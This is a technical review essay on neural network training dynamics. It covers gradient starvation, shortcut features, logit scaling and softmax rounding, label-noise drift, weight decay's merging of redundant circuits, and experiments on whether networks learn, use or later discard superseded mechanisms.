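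Depth alone does not produce this preference. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) cites a proof that fully connected linear networks of any depth end up with the same preference as a single layer. In those networks the features share the later layers, so a second feature doesn't need a whole path of its own. How strongly two features compete at the end of training therefore depends on how much of the network they share.

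Soudry and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network without weight decay for 4,000 passes through its data. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, but the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, cite a theoretical estimate that plain gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok under cross-entropy without weight decay.

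### Logit scaling and rounding

Much of the remaining gradient does not change the network's answers. In a network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every logit by c^L. If all the training answers are already right, scaling up the weights (c > 1) lowers the loss without changing any answers. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this scaling naïve loss minimisation in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113 and found that, once the networks had fitted the data, the weight updates aligned closely with the scaling direction. The cosine similarity between the two reached 0.9 in the output layers.

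Scaling the weights does not consolidate redundant mechanisms. If two circuits with the same number of layers contribute 6 and 2 to a margin, scaling might raise these to 12 and 4, but their ratio would stay the same.

The shrinking gradient eventually reaches the limits of computer arithmetic. To calculate the probability of the correct answer, standard software adds e^(−m) to 1, where the margin m measures how far the correct logit exceeds the others combined. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1, so at a large enough margin the correct answer's gradient is exactly zero. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, put the threshold at a margin of 16.6 for 32-bit numbers, 36.7 for 64-bit numbers and 5.5 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format. A margin of 5.5 corresponds to a probability of 99.6%.

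Prieto and colleagues call this rounding Softmax Collapse. They found that accuracy on unseen sums stopped improving when it set in, which happened earlier with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit numbers. Setting the gradients for the correct answers to zero by hand stopped the improvement in much the same way. The persistence argument describes these networks well, except that their learning stopped because of rounding.

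When the researchers replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, and so avoids the rounding, the networks grokked without weight decay. In a second experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, and the networks learned the general method without first going through a period of pure memorisation. The gradient on the training data therefore pointed partly towards the better method, but the scaling of the weights had masked that part. The theory behind this covers networks in which scaling the weights scales the logits exactly or nearly so, and the experiments used small networks on small tasks.

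A network's weights keep changing even after it reaches the rounding threshold. Rounding sets the gradient for the correct answer to zero but leaves the tiny gradients for the wrong answers, so the gradients no longer cancel. Liu and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions about the last layer, that this imbalance makes the layer's average weight vector and average input grow exponentially, each driving the other. Eventually some examples drop back below the threshold and their gradients return.

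Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running average of the recent size of its gradient. That average becomes tiny during the quiet period, so the weights take a very large step when the gradients return. Liu and colleagues typically saw an update about 50 times as large as the one before, which raised the loss back to the level of guessing. In one task, modular division, each spike in loss came with a jump in accuracy on unseen problems.

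Barron and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the spikes offer a way out of a bad solution. When they rearranged the formula so that it no longer loses the small term, the spikes disappeared. In a network with neither weight decay nor normalisation, a single spike cut accuracy on unseen data from 61% to 23%, while the corrected version continued smoothly to 85%. They add that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

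### Small gradients under Adam

Adam poses a more general problem for the persistence argument, because a small gradient need not produce a small step. In the earlier photograph example, where the weight on ears was 5 and the weight on whiskers was 0, gradient descent changed the whisker weight by 0.0067η, where η is the learning rate. Adam divides the gradient of 0.0067 by the gradient's recent size plus a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient stayed constant, this ratio would be close to 1 and the step would be close to η.

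As the margin grows, however, the gradient shrinks and the running average lags behind it. With a learning rate of 0.001 and Adam's usual settings, this lag reduces the step to about a quarter of η. The step stays near that size until the gradient approaches ε, at a margin of about 18.4. By then the whisker weight would have grown to 6.7 and supply over a third of the margin. Reaching that margin takes 25,000 to 30,000 steps, whereas plain gradient descent would need about 50 billion.

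This calculation assumes that every step uses the same photograph. With a real dataset, Adam rescales the gradient from the whole batch, so a solved example still contributes very little compared with an unsolved one. Adam compensates for gradients that have shrunk on every example, but a feature that helps only on solved examples remains at a disadvantage while other examples are unsolved.

Large steps late in training do not necessarily improve a network. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026), van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog trained a four-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, using squared error. With Adam's default ε, the loss became unstable, accuracy fell, and more and more neurons went dead, meaning they output zero for every training image. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ kept the loss stable. Tiny gradients did remove components from this network,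 but they did so by causing oversized steps that harmed both useful and superfluous neurons.

### Noise in the training steps

Most networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The batches differ, so the weights keep jittering even where the average gradient is zero. This jitter might move a network away from a poor solution, but it stops if the network fits every example perfectly, because each example's own gradient is then zero. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) concludes that ordinary stochastic gradient descent would stay fixed at such a point.

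The noise survives if the training targets themselves are noisy. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied training in which every step adds a fresh random error to the target. For squared error they proved that a perfectly fitted solution is stable under this noise only if it locally minimises

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇h(xᵢ, θ)‖²

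among the solutions with zero training error. Here h(xᵢ, θ) is the output on example i with weights θ, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. R is therefore large when small changes to the weights would change the outputs a lot.

The zero-loss solutions of a large network usually form a connected surface, so the weights can move along it without changing the network's output on any training example. Noise repeatedly pushes the weights slightly off this surface, and the gradient pulls them back. Because these pushes average to zero but their squares do not, they leave a slow, steady drift along the surface towards places where the loss curves less steeply and where R is also smaller.

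The drift per step is proportional to η², so the weights take on the order of 1/η² steps to move appreciably, or about a million at a learning rate of 0.001. The proof by Blanc and colleagues covers only about η^(−1.6) steps, roughly 63,000 at the same rate. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to the full 1/η² steps and to other kinds of noise. Their theorem applies in the limit of very small learning rates and requires the zero-loss solutions near the path of training to form a smooth surface.

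Li and colleagues also prove that the drift removes unnecessary coefficients in one kind of model. The model is a weighted sum of d inputs, of which only κ matter, and each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights. From large starting weights, gradient descent alone fits the data by spreading small coefficients over all the inputs, and it needs a number of examples proportional to d to predict well. With label noise, the drift reduces a weighted sum of the absolute coefficients and brings the unnecessary ones to zero, so a number of examples proportional to κ ln d is enough. With 10 relevant inputs among 10,000, d is 10,000 and κ ln d is about 92.

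There is some evidence for the effect in larger networks. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* reports experiments that started from two solutions with 100% training accuracy but poor accuracy on new data. Training with cross-entropy and labels replaced at random with probability 0.2 escaped from both. Even from the solution built to generalise badly, it came within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary training from random weights.

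But a solution with a smaller R does not necessarily have fewer mechanisms. Blanc and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer and a single training example, and prove that after the drift has settled, every hidden neuron is either silent or one of at most two kinds. The theorem does not limit how many neurons of each kind there are, so a hundred identical neurons could all remain active.

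Noise can also favour the feature that small weights do not. In the two-path example, R = 2(u₁ + a²u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the products of the two paths. R is 2M when the stronger feature supplies an output M, but only 2aM when the weaker one does. The weaker feature needs larger weights, but errors in those weights affect the output less. Label noise would thus tend to make the network rely more on the feature that gradient descent had starved.

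This would hardly affect a path whose two weights are both close to zero, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight. The essay *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* describes the same obstacle in simulations with one or two weights. When the loss curved upwards in at least one direction around a valley of zero-loss solutions, noise in that direction let the weights zigzag along the valley to its flattest point. When the loss was flat to second order in every direction, the noise died out and the weights stopped moving.

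Ordinary training doesn't add noise to the targets, so these results apply to it only if the data are already noisy. Blanc and colleagues point out that their method is equivalent to training on two copies of each example with slightly different targets, which no model can fit at once. They suggest that data that are hard to fit might have a similar effect, but don't prove it. Text is somewhat like this, since the same words can continue in many ways.

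### Weight decay

Weight decay needs neither noise nor unsolved examples. Its effect on redundant mechanisms depends on how many weights multiply each other along a path.

Suppose a path consists of L weights in a row and contributes their product, u, to the output. The sum of the squared weights is smallest when all L are equal. Each is then u^(1/L), and the squares add up to L·u^(2/L). If k such paths share a total output U equally, each contributes U/k, and the sum of all the squared weights is

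k · L · (U/k)^(2/L) = L · U^(2/L) · k^(1−2/L).

Splitting the output over k paths therefore multiplies the squared norm by k^(1−2/L). With a total output of 8, the sums are as follows.

| Weights per path (L) | One path | Two equal paths | Cheaper arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 | Two paths |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | Neither |
| 3 | 12 | 15.1 | One path |
| 4 | 11.3 | 16 | One path |

Weight decay thus spreads the work of single weights, is indifferent between identical two-weight paths, and favours concentration when paths are longer.

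To find out how fast it concentrates the work, consider two identical paths trained by plain gradient descent. Decay equalises the weights within each path, so a single number v can stand for all of them. It changes at the rate

dv/dt = −λv + g·v^(L−1),

where λ is the decay coefficient and g is the error signal multiplied by the strength of the feature. The first term is the decay, and the second comes from the loss, since the slope of a product with respect to one factor is the product of the others. Training settles where the two terms cancel, which means that g·v^(L−2) = λ. With weight decay, then, the error signal does not fade away. It stops shrinking when it is just large enough to hold the weights up.

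Now make the weights in one path larger by a small amount δ and those in the other smaller by δ. To first order the total output stays the same, and so does g. The imbalance therefore changes at the rate

dδ/dt = −λδ + (L−1)·g·v^(L−2)·δ = (L−2)·λ·δ,

where the last step uses the balance condition. At L = 1 the imbalance shrinks, and at L = 2 it stays as it is. At L = 3 or more it grows exponentially, so an equal split is unstable and one path takes over.

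The merging speed depends only on the decay coefficient, the learning rate and the length of the paths, not on how well the network fits its data. With L = 3, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the imbalance grows by 0.003% per step. If the weights in one path start 1% larger than those in the other and the total output stays constant, they become twice as large after about 147,000 steps. Their path then supplies eight-ninths of the output. The other path's share falls below 1% after about another 42,000 steps. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, the merging would be ten times slower.

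Cross-entropy without weight decay would change the weights in the same direction, but with almost no effect. If the two paths began with a combined margin of 8 and the same 1% difference, the margin would have to exceed four million before one path's weights were twice the other's.

Two-weight paths behave differently when their features differ in strength than when they are exact copies. If one feature has strength 1 and the other has strength a < 1, the stronger path balances at g = λ, and the weights in the weaker path shrink at the rate λ(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and the same training settings, the weaker path's contribution halves about every 116,000 steps. Given enough time, weight decay would remove the weaker path completely, although cross-entropy alone would have kept it.

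The same decay that removes redundant circuits can also make gradient starvation permanent. With three or more weights per path, decay shrinks the smaller of otherwise identical paths, whether it is an old circuit being removed or a new one that has barely formed. A feature that arrives late and is only as good as the established one therefore never catches up. To grow from small weights, it would need some advantage, such as correctly handling examples that the established circuit gets wrong.

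Label noise acts in the opposite direction to weight decay on these longer paths. With an output of 8 and L = 3, R is 48 for a single path and about 38 for two equal ones, so the drift favours an even split. In a network trained with both noisy targets and weight decay, the net effect would depend on their relative strengths.

The merging rate holds only for plain gradient descent on identical paths that share no weights. Circuits in a real network share components, differ in strength and are right on different examples, so 150,000 steps is at best a rough guide to how long trained networks take to drop a circuit. The calculation doesn't apply to Adam, which rescales the error-driven part of each step before combining it with the decay. Barron and colleagues found that with weight decay and their corrected loss, Adam's margins level off near ln(1/ε), or about 18.4 at the default ε. They did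 not examine how the network divides that margin among its circuits.

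## Experiments in which one feature blocks another

In the first experiments on gradient starvation, researchers trained a network on data with an easy shortcut, then tested it on data where the shortcut no longer worked. A large drop in accuracy shows that the network relied on the shortcut, but not whether it failed to learn the alternative or learned it and gave it too little weight. In later experiments, researchers tried to distinguish these possibilities by reading features out of the network's internal activity.

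### Brightened dogs and two crescents

Tachet des Combes and colleagues rescaled pixel values, which normally run from 0 to 255, to between 0 and 127 in 12,500 photographs of cats and between 128 and 255 in 12,500 photographs of dogs, so brightness alone identified the animal. A standard deep image network trained on these pictures classified all of the modified test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the unmodified ones, which is worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that brightness had starved every other feature, including whiskers and outlines.

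The data don't establish that conclusion, because a network that had learned both brightness and whiskers would also fail on unmodified photographs if brightness contributed more to its logits.

Pezeshki and colleagues ran a better controlled test with points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. In one version, no straight line separates the crescents, so a network needs both coordinates. In the other, a slight shift opens a narrow gap between them, and horizontal position alone is enough to tell the classes apart. A network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary in the first version. In the second, it used only the horizontal coordinate, which left the boundary very close to some points.

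Lack of capacity can't explain this, because the same network used the vertical coordinate when the data required it. The shift removed exactly the points that a classifier using only horizontal position would get wrong, which also removed the error signal for learning anything else. Weight decay, dropout (switching off random neurons during training), batch normalisation (rescaling the activity within each batch) and the Adam optimiser all failed to produce a curved boundary. The logit penalty, which raises the loss as the network grows more confident, produced one.

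Training beyond the standard 10,000 steps did not help either. However, margins grow only with the logarithm of training time once the data are fitted, so no practical run could rule out an eventual recovery.

### What the logit penalty changed

The best-known result for the logit penalty comes from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label on 90% of the images in one training set and 80% in another, which Pezeshki and colleagues pooled, but on only 10% in the test set. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on greyscale images.

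The penalised network still used colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, the ordinary network and the penalised one both scored 9.4%, so both were answering by colour. A network trained with invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for rules that hold equally well across several training sets, scored 49.6% and was effectively guessing. The ordinary network was completely confident in its wrong answers, but the penalised network was much less so, which is why shape could outweigh colour once the digits were restored. The penalty added a second feature without removing the shortcut, so relieving starvation may leave a network with more mechanisms than before.

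Low accuracy on this test is not good evidence of starvation. Colour is right on about 85% of the pooled training images (log odds of 1.73) and shape on 75% (log odds of 1.10). A network that had learned both features perfectly and weighted them by their reliability would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and so would score 10% on the test set.

The penalised network instead followed shape, and got only 70.0% of the training images right, although colour alone would have given it 85%. Relief from starvation can explain why the network learned shape, but not why it then relied on shape over colour. The tuning may partly explain this, because Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings with access to the test conditions, including the decision to switch the penalty on at step 450. They present the result only as a sign that the penalty offers some control over what a network learns.

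The gain on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, has a similar weakness. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the 162,000 training images, so a network can do well by treating men as dark-haired. An ordinary network averaged 94.61% accuracy but classified only 40.35% of blond men correctly. The penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.24% but lowered the average to 91.64%. A method that uses explicit group information during training reached 87.78% on blond men.

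This version of the penalty pulls the logits towards a target value instead of zero. It has a separate target and strength for each hair colour, and the researchers chose all four numbers to maximise accuracy on the worst group. Using different targets could make the network more likely to predict "blond" in general, which would improve accuracy on blond men even if the network had learned no new feature.

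On CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7% on adversarial images, whose pixels have been altered slightly to cause errors. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 93%. A network that relies on more features should be harder to fool in this way, but the experiment did not measure which features the network used.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients diminishing during training. In its own account, networks first learn from a few coarse patterns of light and dark, whose gradients then starve those of the finer detail. When the training images lack the coarse patterns, a network can learn from the fine detail because nothing competes with it. This fits starvation well, but it would also fit a bias toward coarse patterns when both are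 present.

Some slow learning called starvation involves no competition between features. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the term to transformers, the networks behind current language models. It assumes that the loss curves much more steeply along the weight directions that serve syntax than along those that serve meaning, so syntax dominates each update. But the paper approximates the loss by a quadratic function, in which the gradient along each of these directions depends only on the error remaining in that direction. The network would therefore learn meaning just as slowly if there were no syntax to learn.

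### Whether the network has learned the feature it does not use

A decoder is a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from a finished network's internal activity. If it succeeds on new examples, the activity contains information about the feature, whether or not the network uses it.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties predicted the answer perfectly. After training, one of these two properties was always much easier to decode from the network than the other. Networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. As the theorems would suggest, this order matches how easily the features could be decoded from an untrained network.

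In some layers, the unused feature was harder to decode after training than before. Starvation alone doesn't predict this, since a missing gradient would leave the feature as it was. The changes that improved colour detection may have overwritten information about shape, or the small amount of weight decay used in training may have weakened it. Even so, the unused features usually remained partly decodable.

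In a second experiment, each input was a string of 32 binary digits. The first half contained an easy feature that a single layer can extract, and the second half contained a hard one, based on XOR (whether two bits differ), that takes more computation. The network preferred the easy feature even when it predicted the answer only 80% of the time and the hard one did so 90% of the time. A decoder could read the easy feature even when it was useless for the task, but could read the hard one only when the network was using it. More powerful decoders hardly did better. The individual digits could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, but the network had not learned to combine them.

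Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A network trained only on images with matching backgrounds got 38.4% right in its worst group of test images. When the birds were shown against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The first network could therefore recognise birds. But it had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may have had that ability before it encountered the background shortcut.

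Their experiments with two-part images avoid this problem. The top half showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed one of a pair that was harder to classify (7 or 9, coat or dress, car or truck). When the shortcut was right on every training image, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of images with mismatched halves. A decoder could still recover the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but it failed for the vehicles. When the shortcut was right on 99% of the training images, the decoder recovered the bottom half for all three pairs, almost as well as a network trained on bottom halves alone.

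One counterexample in a hundred was thus enough for these networks to learn the harder feature. In the calculation by Qiu and colleagues, a shortcut that fails this often cuts the push towards the better feature to 4% of its original size, but apparently that can still be enough for a network to learn the feature.

If the information is there, it should be possible to make the network use it without retraining it from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer of a trained network, which turns features into logits, and trained only the new layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut didn't help. Accuracy on the worst group rose on all four of their benchmarks.

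| Dataset and task | Shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences are related | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups of people | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The CelebA result weakens the evidence from the earlier experiment with the logit penalty. Retraining one layer helped the worst group at least as much as the penalty did, without changing the learned features. The comparison isn't exact, because retraining required balanced examples with known groups. Still, the result shows that a network can fail on blond men even when it has already learned the features for recognising their hair.

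Starvation could affect whether a network learns a feature or whether it uses one it has learned. The two are hard to separate because the weights in the last layer are also learned by gradient descent, from the same error signal as all the others. A feature might form in the earlier layers and still starve in the last one, if the weight that should pass it on to the answer stops growing. On Waterbirds, the bird does contribute to the answer, though the background can outweigh it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for an image are close to the sum of the logits for its background and those for the bird.

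Retraining the last layer also has limits. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape, and follow shape in only 21.4% of images where the two conflict. Retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar add that no theory yet justifies assuming that a network learns both features.

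Evidence is also mixed on where in a network the core feature gets lost. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared the effects of training different layers on skewed and on clean data. The shallow layers contributed most to encoding the shortcut, and the deep layers contributed most to forgetting the core feature. This is consistent with the idea that useful information survives the early layers, but the damage occurred throughout the network, not just in the last layer.

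The length of training may also matter. In neural collapse, the features that reach the last layer become nearly identical for all examples of a class, which would erase any other information they contained. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of this on the same four benchmarks within the usual number of training steps. It happened later, if at all. The hidden features may therefore survive partly because training usually stops before neural collapse can erase them.

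A decoder can recover a lot of information even from an untrained network, so the decoding results don't show that the network learned every decodable feature.

The networks most clearly failed to learn the XOR feature and the difference between cars and trucks. Both were much harder to extract than the shortcut beside them, and a decoder could not make up for what the network had not computed in either case.

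### When a saturated shortcut helps

In most of these experiments, a more reliable shortcut made results worse, but Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a task where it improved them. They trained small transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often this gave the right answer in training, from 50% (chance) to 90%.

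Each setting used 30 networks with different random starting weights, each trained for 15,000 passes through 16,384 examples. A run counted as a success if the network got all 2,048 test examples right at any checkpoint. The shortcut gave the wrong answer on every test example. The networks had one or two layers, each with one or two attention heads, which move information between positions in the input.

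| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the rise in two-layer networks to what they call shortcut saturation. Once a network has learned the shortcut, its error on most examples is small, so their gradients shrink. Its error stays large on the minority where the shortcut fails. This helps the network learn the better rule, because the examples that require it now have more influence on training.

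By the earlier calculation, a network that uses only a 90% shortcut has an error signal of 0.1 where the shortcut is right and 0.9 where it is wrong, a ratio of 9. Chou and Hoang measured gradient ratios of 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head networks and 16.8 on average in the two-layer, two-head ones. The shortcut is right on nine times as many examples as it is wrong on, so at a ratio of 9 the two groups contribute equally to the gradient. At 16.8, the smaller group contributes almost twice as much as the larger one.

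A high ratio is not enough to make a network stop using the shortcut. The one-layer networks had a ratio of about 9 but used the shortcut throughout training, and the gradients from the two groups pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Chou and Hoang suggest that the two rules compete for the same weights in a single layer, whereas a second layer gives the better rule a place to form. In the successful two-layer networks, the gradients no longer opposed each other by the end of training.

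The explanation also conflicts with the results for the two-layer, two-head networks, which succeeded with a weaker error signal and failed with a stronger one. When the shortcut is no better than chance, the signal stays near 0.5 on every example, and all of it is available for learning the sum. With a saturated 90% shortcut, the average signal is only 0.18, yet this is the case where the networks succeeded, so too little signal can't explain the failures.

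Both the shortcut and the full rule require a network to know which numbers are odd. Chou and Hoang measured how well the attention heads encoded this, with a maximum possible score of 0.867. In two-layer, two-head networks with a 90% shortcut, the score was already 0.80 when the shortcut was at its strongest. With a 50% shortcut, the corresponding score was only 0.29. The 90% shortcut may therefore have taught the network half of the better rule, a useful first step that networks with the 50% shortcut may have lacked. If so, the imbalance between the gradients would be less important than it looks. The evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, so it doesn't establish which of the two accounts is correct.

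The effect of the shortcut's reliability also appeared in three related tasks. In one, the answer was the sum's remainder after division by 3, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 90% of runs when the shortcut was right half the time and in 93% when it was right 15% of the time, but never when it was right a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. A shortcut that is wrong more often than chance still carries information, so this result fits both accounts. The advantage of depth was less robust. When the shortcut in the remainder task was based on the largest number, the best one-layer networks succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer networks in 27%.

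Experiments on images provide some further evidence that counterexamples can make a network rely less on a shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked individual neurons in a network trained on Colored MNIST at a high learning rate. A neuron's reliance on colour grew for a while and then dropped after a single large update, which the paper tentatively attributes to images with misleading colours.

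Some networks learned the better rule and then lost it. When Chou and Hoang raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks with a 90% shortcut still reached a perfect score at some point. But 15 of those 21 then went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut, and only 6 kept the better rule. The calculation for parallel paths showed that weight decay can remove an unnecessary mechanism, but here it seems to have removed the better rule. Some networks also regressed under the milder decay, so the 77% in the table may include networks that later lost the rule. Whether the shortcut survives inside the networks that keep the better rule is a separate question about removal.

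### Fading out a supplied aid

Researchers can also supply the competing mechanism themselves. In *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one into small transformers and then removed it. The main task was associative recall, in which the network sees a list of paired symbols and then must give the partner of one of them. The built-in mechanism was an adjustable term that made each attention head favour positions at certain distances, and a gate between 0 and 1 set the term's strength.

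Networks that could set the gate freely came to depend on the aid. Their accuracy was 77.2% with it and 9.5% when the researchers switched it off at the end. The other training schedules differed only in when and how the aid disappeared.

| Training schedule | Accuracy without the aid |
|---|---|
| Aid available throughout | 9.5% |
| Aid never available | 9.1% |
| Aid removed abruptly at step 600 | 9.7% |
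| Aid removed abruptly at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| Aid available throughout, then 2,550 more steps without it | 17.8% |
| Aid faded out between steps 600 and 1,050 | 73.4% |

Starvation seems to explain the first row, because the aid reduces the error from which the networks could learn a replacement. But networks with the aid still got almost a quarter of the answers wrong, so their error signal had not vanished. A large error was also not enough by itself, since abruptly removing the aid raised the error at once without restoring most of the networks' ability to learn the task.

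Yang and colleagues argue that the direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. When the aid is removed abruptly, the loss is high, but the gradient may barely point towards a circuit that could perform the task without the aid. A gradual fade changes the problem a little at a time, so the network can adjust at each stage while the remaining aid still guides it. Several smooth schedules worked about equally well, whereas a fade in two large steps reached only 21.2%.

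In the three networks traced, the aid was gone by step 1,050. The attention heads needed for unaided recall became important at around step 1,200, and the heads that pick out the correct partner were clearly visible by step 1,500. The circuit was therefore unfinished when the aid disappeared, and the fade seems to have left the weights in a state from which ordinary training could build it.

Fading the aid gradually also helped in a second task, which involved continuing repeated sequences, but it made little difference when the networks had to infer a linear function from examples. Networks that never had the aid could still learn the linear task, reaching a loss of 0.072, compared with 0.065 after a fade.

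## Experiments on whether superseded circuits are removed

To test removal, researchers need a network that has learned two ways of getting the same answers, and inputs on which the two disagree. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* met both needs with strings of opening and closing brackets, which it trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject. In training, the strings to accept had equal numbers of the two brackets and were properly nested, while those to reject had unequal numbers. A network could therefore get every training string right either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

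### A leftover rule in bracket networks

The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested, such as "())(". A network that counts brackets accepts all of these strings, and one that checks nesting rejects them all. Eighteen networks followed a third rule and accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. On strings like the training data, this rule would accept every valid string and half of the invalid ones, so it would be right only 75% of the time. The 18 networks scored at least 99% on strings like the training data, so they must also have contained a better method.

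Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 (60%) finished with the first-symbol rule. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up counting. No deeper network finished with the first-symbol rule, with or without weight decay.

Copies of the networks saved earlier in training support the view that the rule is left over from early training. Most one-layer networks seem to have passed through a phase of judging unfamiliar strings by the first bracket. This phase always ended in networks trained with weight decay. It also ended in some, but not all, of those trained without it, so decay was not necessary for removing the rule. The researchers could check individual judgments at only five points in training. At other points, they inferred the rule from an accuracy of about 55%, the share of test strings that start with a closing bracket.

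Nobody has located the circuit for the first-symbol rule. The researchers hypothesise that the networks learned to suppress the rule on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. A simpler explanation also fits the training data. A network that accepts a string only if the numbers of opening and closing brackets match *and* the first bracket is an opening one would make no training errors. The numbers always match in the test strings, so the first bracket alone would determine the network's answer. The network would not need to suppress the first-symbol check, because no acceptable training string starts with a closing bracket. Counting is enough to classify the training strings, so the check would be redundant, but the loss would never penalise it.

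Ablation on familiar data could easily miss a leftover of this kind. Forcing every attention head to spread its attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed accuracy on unfamiliar strings a great deal. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Weight decay did not remove everything unhelpful. It made one type of attention head more common even though ablating those heads improved the detection of bad nesting on unfamiliar strings.

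### Memorising neurons after grokking

Grokking, the late jump in accuracy on unseen data, shows that a network has learned a general method, but it doesn't show what happened to the method the network used before. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks grokked arithmetic tasks without weight decay while their weights grew. Grokking therefore doesn't require weight decay to remove memorised answers first, and finding evidence of removal requires examining the network's internals.

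Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked at individual neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of three of them. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and trained on 1,000 examples with hinge loss and weight decay. To find which neurons determined the network's predictions, the researchers deleted the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until any further deletion would change a prediction.

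Before the jump, a large share of the network determined its answers. Afterwards, six neurons did so in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these neurons began to grow rapidly shortly before the jump, while those of most others, including neurons that had been prominent during memorisation, shrank towards zero. This is good evidence of removal, because the old mechanism lost its weights as well as its influence on the answers.

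Hinge loss gives no error signal once every margin has reached 1, so without weight decay the persistence argument should apply in full. Weight decay shrinks the weights until some margins fall below 1 and the signal returns. Even so, none of the five runs reached the smallest possible solution, which computes the product of three such numbers with four neurons.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 97 and replaced some of the training answers with random ones, which a network can learn only by memorising them. In one set of runs, with 35% of the answers random, networks trained without regularisation (any measure that discourages overfitting, such as weight decay) learned the random answers and also got nearly all unseen sums right.

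The two abilities depended on different neurons. Only the neurons serving the general method had weights that rose and fell in a regular wave as the input number increased. When Doshi and colleagues deleted the least wave-like neurons first, accuracy on the random answers fell while accuracy on unseen sums stayed high. Deleting the most wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect.

With enough weight decay or dropout, wave-like neurons replaced almost all the memorising ones. The networks first learned the general method and only later lost the memorised answers. Training accuracy then dropped from 100% to about 65%, because the networks now gave the correct sums for the examples labelled with random answers.

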